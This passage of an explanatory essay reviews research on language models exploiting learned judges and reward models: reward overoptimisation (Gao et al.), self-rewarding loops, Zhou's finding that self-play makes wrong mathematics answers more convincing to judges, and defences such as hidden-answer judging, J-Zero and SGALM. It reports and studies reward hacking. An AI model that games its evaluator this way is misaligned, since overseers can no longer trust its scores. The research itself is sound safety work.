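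*GAN-Style Training for Jokes*, a blog post about training a 3B Llama model, illustrates why the distinction matters. In the first version, the discriminator's loss fell to 0.0002 and only 55 per cent of the jokes were unique, which suggests that the discriminator overpowered the generator and that the generator's output suffered mode collapse. The author then slowed the discriminator's training and removed duplicates. After these changes, the generator fooled the discriminator 48 per cent of the time on average, and every joke was unique. But one joke repeated the same sentence about lobster more than 15 times, and a model judge gave it 7.9 out of 10. The generator was not trained on the judge's scores, but a generator that was could have exploited this error. Neither the balance between the networks nor the count of unique jokes revealed the error.

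### Overoptimisation of a frozen reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) systematically measured the exploitation of reward models. The paper starts from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, and gives both discriminators and reward models as examples of static learned models to which the law applies.

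Gao and colleagues needed so many measurements that human judgments were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of these labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score. They optimised with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest.

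The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score continued to rise. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original one. The gold score followed

R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning

where α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly the proxy's errors catch up with it. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance a developer can safely go. Larger reward models had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues fitted the first formula to data with n up to 1,000 and then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

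Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the decline. If the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions, each extra point of proxy score brings on average

Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(noise)]

points of quality. With equal variances, half of every gain is real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for instance, it may continue to reward length far beyond the point where length helps.

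A KL penalty made training stop closer to the original model, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without it. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should help more. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gain of β · d · log k. With invented values of α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one reward model gives a gold score of 3.1 and four successive ones give 7.3. This assumes α and β stay the same at every stage. The fresh labels also have to come from a source other than the policy and the reward model, either people or, in this experiment, the gold model.

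The gold model is a limitation because it has the same GPT-3 architecture as the proxies and may share some of their errors. The experiment also leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they really want.

Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

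*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy reward lowers the true reward. Referee exploitation is broader because it also includes cases where quality stays flat.

### Models that reward themselves

A frozen reward model cannot improve while the language model trains. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, proposed to avoid this limit by letting one model do both jobs:

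1. Train a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agree with human rankings.
2. Have a fixed model write new prompts, and have the model in training write four answers to each.
3. Have the same model grade each answer out of 5 against a written rubric.
4. Use DPO to train the model to prefer its highest-graded answer to its lowest-graded one.
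5. Repeat from step 2 with the new model.

This is the purest case of a referee without reference data, because after step 1 the model produces both the answers and the grades. The table shows the results of two rounds.

| Measure | After step 1 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 (%) | 9.9 | 15.4 | 20.4 |
| Agreement of the model's grades with human rankings (%) | 78.7 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
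| Average answer length (first model = 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K mathematics problems solved (%) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |

The model became a slightly better judge without new examples of grading, so a self-rewarding model does not have to deteriorate, at least at first. However, its answers more than doubled in length, and model judges tend to prefer long answers. People also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but these people were the researchers themselves.

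Two rounds are too few to show whether the improvement lasts. The experiment was also not completely self-contained, because Yuan and colleagues used another company's model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop each round. They expected the gains to level off eventually and left open whether the model could exploit its own grades. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly on mathematics.

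A simplified version of the method shows how the loop can reinforce the model's existing preferences. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, takes the reward for an answer to be its log probability under the current model. The model is then trained to make the change in log probability between two rounds match that reward. If training achieves this exactly, every round squares the odds between any two answers. An answer with a probability of 0.60 against a single alternative rises to 0.69, 0.84 and 0.96 in three rounds. This helps if the model's most probable answer is usually right, but the calculation is the same when that answer is wrong, and the wrong answer then becomes more probable. Yuan and colleagues' written rubric may do better, because a model can sometimes recognise an error in an answer it was likely to produce.

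### Convincing wrong answers

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested training a model on its own judgments of mathematics. Qwen3 models answered GSM8K problems and then judged their answers without seeing the correct ones. DPO then trained each model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. A program compared the final answers with the official solutions, but this check did not affect the judging or the training.

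Zhou required answers in a fixed format and switched off extended reasoning to keep accuracy low, so that the judge would have many wrong answers it could accept. The table shows the 4B model's results on the full test of 1,319 problems.

| Measure | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Answers that are correct | 0.209 | 0.202 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 0.651 | 0.906 |

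The first two rows are averages over three training runs, and the last row comes from one of those runs. In a longer test of five rounds on 128 problems, the judge's acceptance rate stayed near 0.9 while accuracy showed no statistically significant change.

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple form. If a is the model's accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers that it rejects, then

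acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a) · f − a · m

With a = 0.20, f = 0.91 and m = 0.035, the gap is 0.72. The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, so a model that is usually right can gain little by exploiting the judge.

The judge could have become more lenient, or the answers could have become more convincing. To separate the two, Zhou froze the original judge and gave it wrong answers from before and after self-play. Its false acceptance rate rose from 0.65 to 0.89 for the 4B model, from 0.44 to 0.93 for the 8B model, and from 0.60 to 0.89 for the 14B model. Because the judge was frozen, the rise must come from changes in the answers. The wrong answers it accepted also became shorter on average, so the usual explanation, that judges prefer longer answers, can't account for the rise.

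In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap hardly changed, so the exploitation came from the judge's reward, not DPO.

### Why more judges did not help

If judges made mistakes independently of each other, a panel of them would catch most wrong answers. Zhou gave the 4B model's answers to other judges that were not used in its training.

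| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before (%) | Wrong answers accepted after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the model itself) | 65 | 91 |
| Qwen3 14B | 57 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76 | 92 |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44 | 55 |

These figures come from one training run. Over three runs, the unanimous panel accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers after self-play.

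All three families of judges share some errors. In the run shown in the table, the panel unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if the judges' errors had been independent. Zhou attributes this to every judge responding to how plausible an answer looks. If they respond to nothing else, every judge accepts the most plausible wrong answers, and no voting rule can filter them out. The data fit this explanation only partly. The false acceptance rate rose by 26 percentage points for the model's own judge but by 9 for Llama, so the model learned much that was specific to its own judge.

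When the model was trained with the panel's unanimous verdicts as the reward, the share of its wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41 to 73 per cent. The 14B judge, which had no part in this reward, accepted 85 per cent of its wrong answers instead of 56.

### A judge that answers first

When Zhou told the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring, it still accepted 72 per cent of the wrong answers. When the judge had to write down its own answer first and could accept only a match, it accepted only 1.2 per cent. Hiding the model's answer until the judge had finished gave similar results, and the judge still accepted 97 per cent of the right answers.

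In three training runs that used this hidden-answer procedure as a reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The procedure prevented exploitation, but the model's accuracy did not improve.

Zhou's explanation is that seeing an answer biases the judge towards it. Extra computation may also have contributed. In a repeat of the experiment with a Gemma model, the ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could write up to 2,048 and reason at length.

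A judge that solves the problem first creates its own reference answer, which is only as reliable as the judge's ability to solve the problem. On programming problems, when an 8B judge wrote a solution first, its overestimate of the answers it selected fell from 0.38 to 0.23. A 1.7B judge's overestimate rose from 0.59 to 0.64, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The method needs a final answer that a program can compare with the reference, so it doesn't extend directly to poems or advice.

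### How general the result is

The largest gaps come from models that Zhou deliberately handicapped. When the 4B model could reason before answering, its accuracy was 0.84 and the gap after self-play was only 0.09. No exploitation appeared on TruthfulQA, where the model was also usually right. Exploitation appeared in three of five training runs with a 12B Gemma model.

The programming experiment is more persuasive evidence that the problem is not limited to handicapped models. A 1.7B model with normal reasoning solved about 30 per cent of the problems, and its judgments already overstated its success by 0.28. Under a slightly different way of counting, picking the solution it rated highest out of 16, instead of taking just one, increased the overestimate from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share that passed hidden tests only rose from 0.27 to 0.29. Gao and colleagues studied the same best-of-n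 sampling, but here true quality stayed flat rather than falling.

Self-play with a Challenger may be especially vulnerable to the Solver exploiting the judge, because the Challenger's harder questions keep accuracy low and leave room for exploitation however capable the Solver becomes.

### J-Zero's co-trained judge

*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains a Challenger, a Solver and a judge in turn. Its test scores rose for at least ten rounds, whereas those of two earlier methods, R-Zero and G-Zero, peaked in the second round and then declined.

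The judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs whose order does not depend on its own scores:

- The Solver's answer ranks above the Challenger's answer to the same question, because only the Solver has trained to answer questions.
- An answer assembled from solutions to several smaller tasks ranks above the Solver's direct answer, because smaller tasks should be easier to get right.

Neither rule guarantees that the preferred answer is better. Chu and colleagues checked the labels with Claude Opus 4.8, a model from outside the game. It agreed with 88 per cent of the first kind in round 1 and about 66 per cent later. It agreed with only 21 per cent of the second kind in round 1 and fewer than half until round 4, then with between 70 and 80 per cent. Each kind makes up half of the judge's training data, so only about 55 per cent of the round 1 labels were right by this measure, barely better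 than chance.

The judge probably survived this because it was good to begin with. It starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model already trained on a large collection of preferences, and it takes only eight training steps per round. So although J-Zero is described as needing "zero data", human preferences enter the game through the judge's starting point, though no new ones are added later.

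The table gives average scores for the 4B model on tests with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks such as writing and advice.

| Version | Checkable | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero without the assembled answers | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| J-Zero without the Challenger's answers | 53.7 | 19.6 |
| Full J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

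J-Zero gains 7.8 of its 9.5 points on checkable tests and 6.8 of its 11.2 points on open-ended ones with a frozen judge, so most of the improvement does not require a judge that changes. R-Zero relies on majority votes and G-Zero has no judge, so their early decline is weak evidence about frozen reward models. The frozen version of J-Zero is a better comparison, and it improved about as fast as the full system for three rounds before levelling off.

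Co-training helped less in other settings. With a smaller judge, it added 0.6 points on checkable tests and 2.8 on open-ended ones. When a 3B Llama model played both Challenger and Solver, the full system improved on the original model by only 1.9 and 0.4 points, respectively. Chu and colleagues used the test scores to decide when to stop each method, which makes all the final scores somewhat optimistic.

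The judge is trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, as in GAD, so the ideal score for each kind of pair is again the logarithm of a density ratio. For the first kind, the ratio is the Solver's probability of an answer divided by the Challenger's. A judge trained to the optimum on these pairs alone would reward answers that are more typical of the Solver than of the Challenger, including the Solver's characteristic flaws. For the second kind, the game resembles GAD, with the assembled answers as the reference data and the Solver's direct answers as the generated samples. It reaches its end point when the direct answers match the assembled ones, but that end point moves as the Solver improves.

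The judge seems to have become harder to exploit. On RM-Bench, an independent test of reward models, its accuracy rose from 92.6 to 94.0 per cent. The gain was largest on pairs where the better answer has the plainer style, from 85.1 to 89.9 per cent. The Solver's accuracy on mathematics also rose, which makes large-scale exploitation unlikely there. The open-ended scores are weaker evidence because other language models awarded them, and Zhou found that different judges can share the same errors.

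J-Zero is compatible with Zhou's experiment. Zhou's judge was the player itself, while J-Zero's was a separate model, trained first on outside preferences and then on labels it had not produced. A hidden check of J-Zero's answers in every round would show directly whether the judge's scores rose faster than accuracy.

### Putting real examples back

Another option is to give the referee reference data again. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, argue that a self-rewarding judge can drift because it has no continuing contact with real data. Their system, SGALM, plays the original GAN game inside one language model:

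1. The model sees four real examples, such as mathematics problems with solutions, and writes a new one.
2. Under a different prompt, it says whether an example is real or fake. The probability of "Real", divided by the combined probability of "Real" and "Fake", is the discriminator's score D.
3. One update trains the model to tell real examples from generated ones, and another uses a policy gradient to make its generated examples score higher.

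The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics (GSM8K), science questions (ARC-Challenge) and programming (MBPP).

| Method | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.0 | 48.0 | 72.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68.6 | 51.4 | 71.6 |
| Self-rewarding | 68.8 | 48.0 | 73.2 |
| SPIN | 69.3 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| SGALM without discriminator training | 70.6 | 52.6 | 73.5 |
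| Full SGALM | 72.7 | 53.0 | 75.1 |

SGALM scores highest on all three tests, but the version without discriminator training comes close, even though its referee never learns from real examples. That version trails by 2.1 points on GSM8K, 0.4 on ARC-Challenge and 1.6 on MBPP, and each score has a reported uncertainty of between 1.2 and 2 points. Real examples probably made the referee more useful, but some of SGALM's advantage must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the real examples in the generator's prompt.

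With the reference data, the discriminator quickly learned to separate real examples from generated ones, an old problem in GANs. Before training, it gave both an average score of about 0.99. After one round, real examples still scored above 0.9, but generated ones scored below 0.2. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by standardising the rewards within each batch, much as GRPO does. New real examples scored about as well as those in the training set, so the discriminator had not simply memorised its data.

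Wu and colleagues report no mode collapse, but their evidence is weak. In the fourth round, 28 per cent of the generated mathematics problems began with a bakery. The untrained model showed a similar tendency, so training may not have caused it. Longer openings also varied more. Counting different kinds of problem would be a better test.

A discriminator that separates real from generated text also doesn't check whether a solution is correct, but SGALM's scores were still useful for choosing training data. Wu and colleagues kept the highest-scoring eighth of its generated problems and added them to the real ones to train a smaller model. That model reached 59.7 per cent accuracy with four times as many generated problems as real ones, compared with 57.2 per cent with real problems alone. Adding unfiltered problems from the original model instead lowered accuracy to 54.3 per cent. The two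 generated sets differed in both generator and filtering, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the discriminator contributed.
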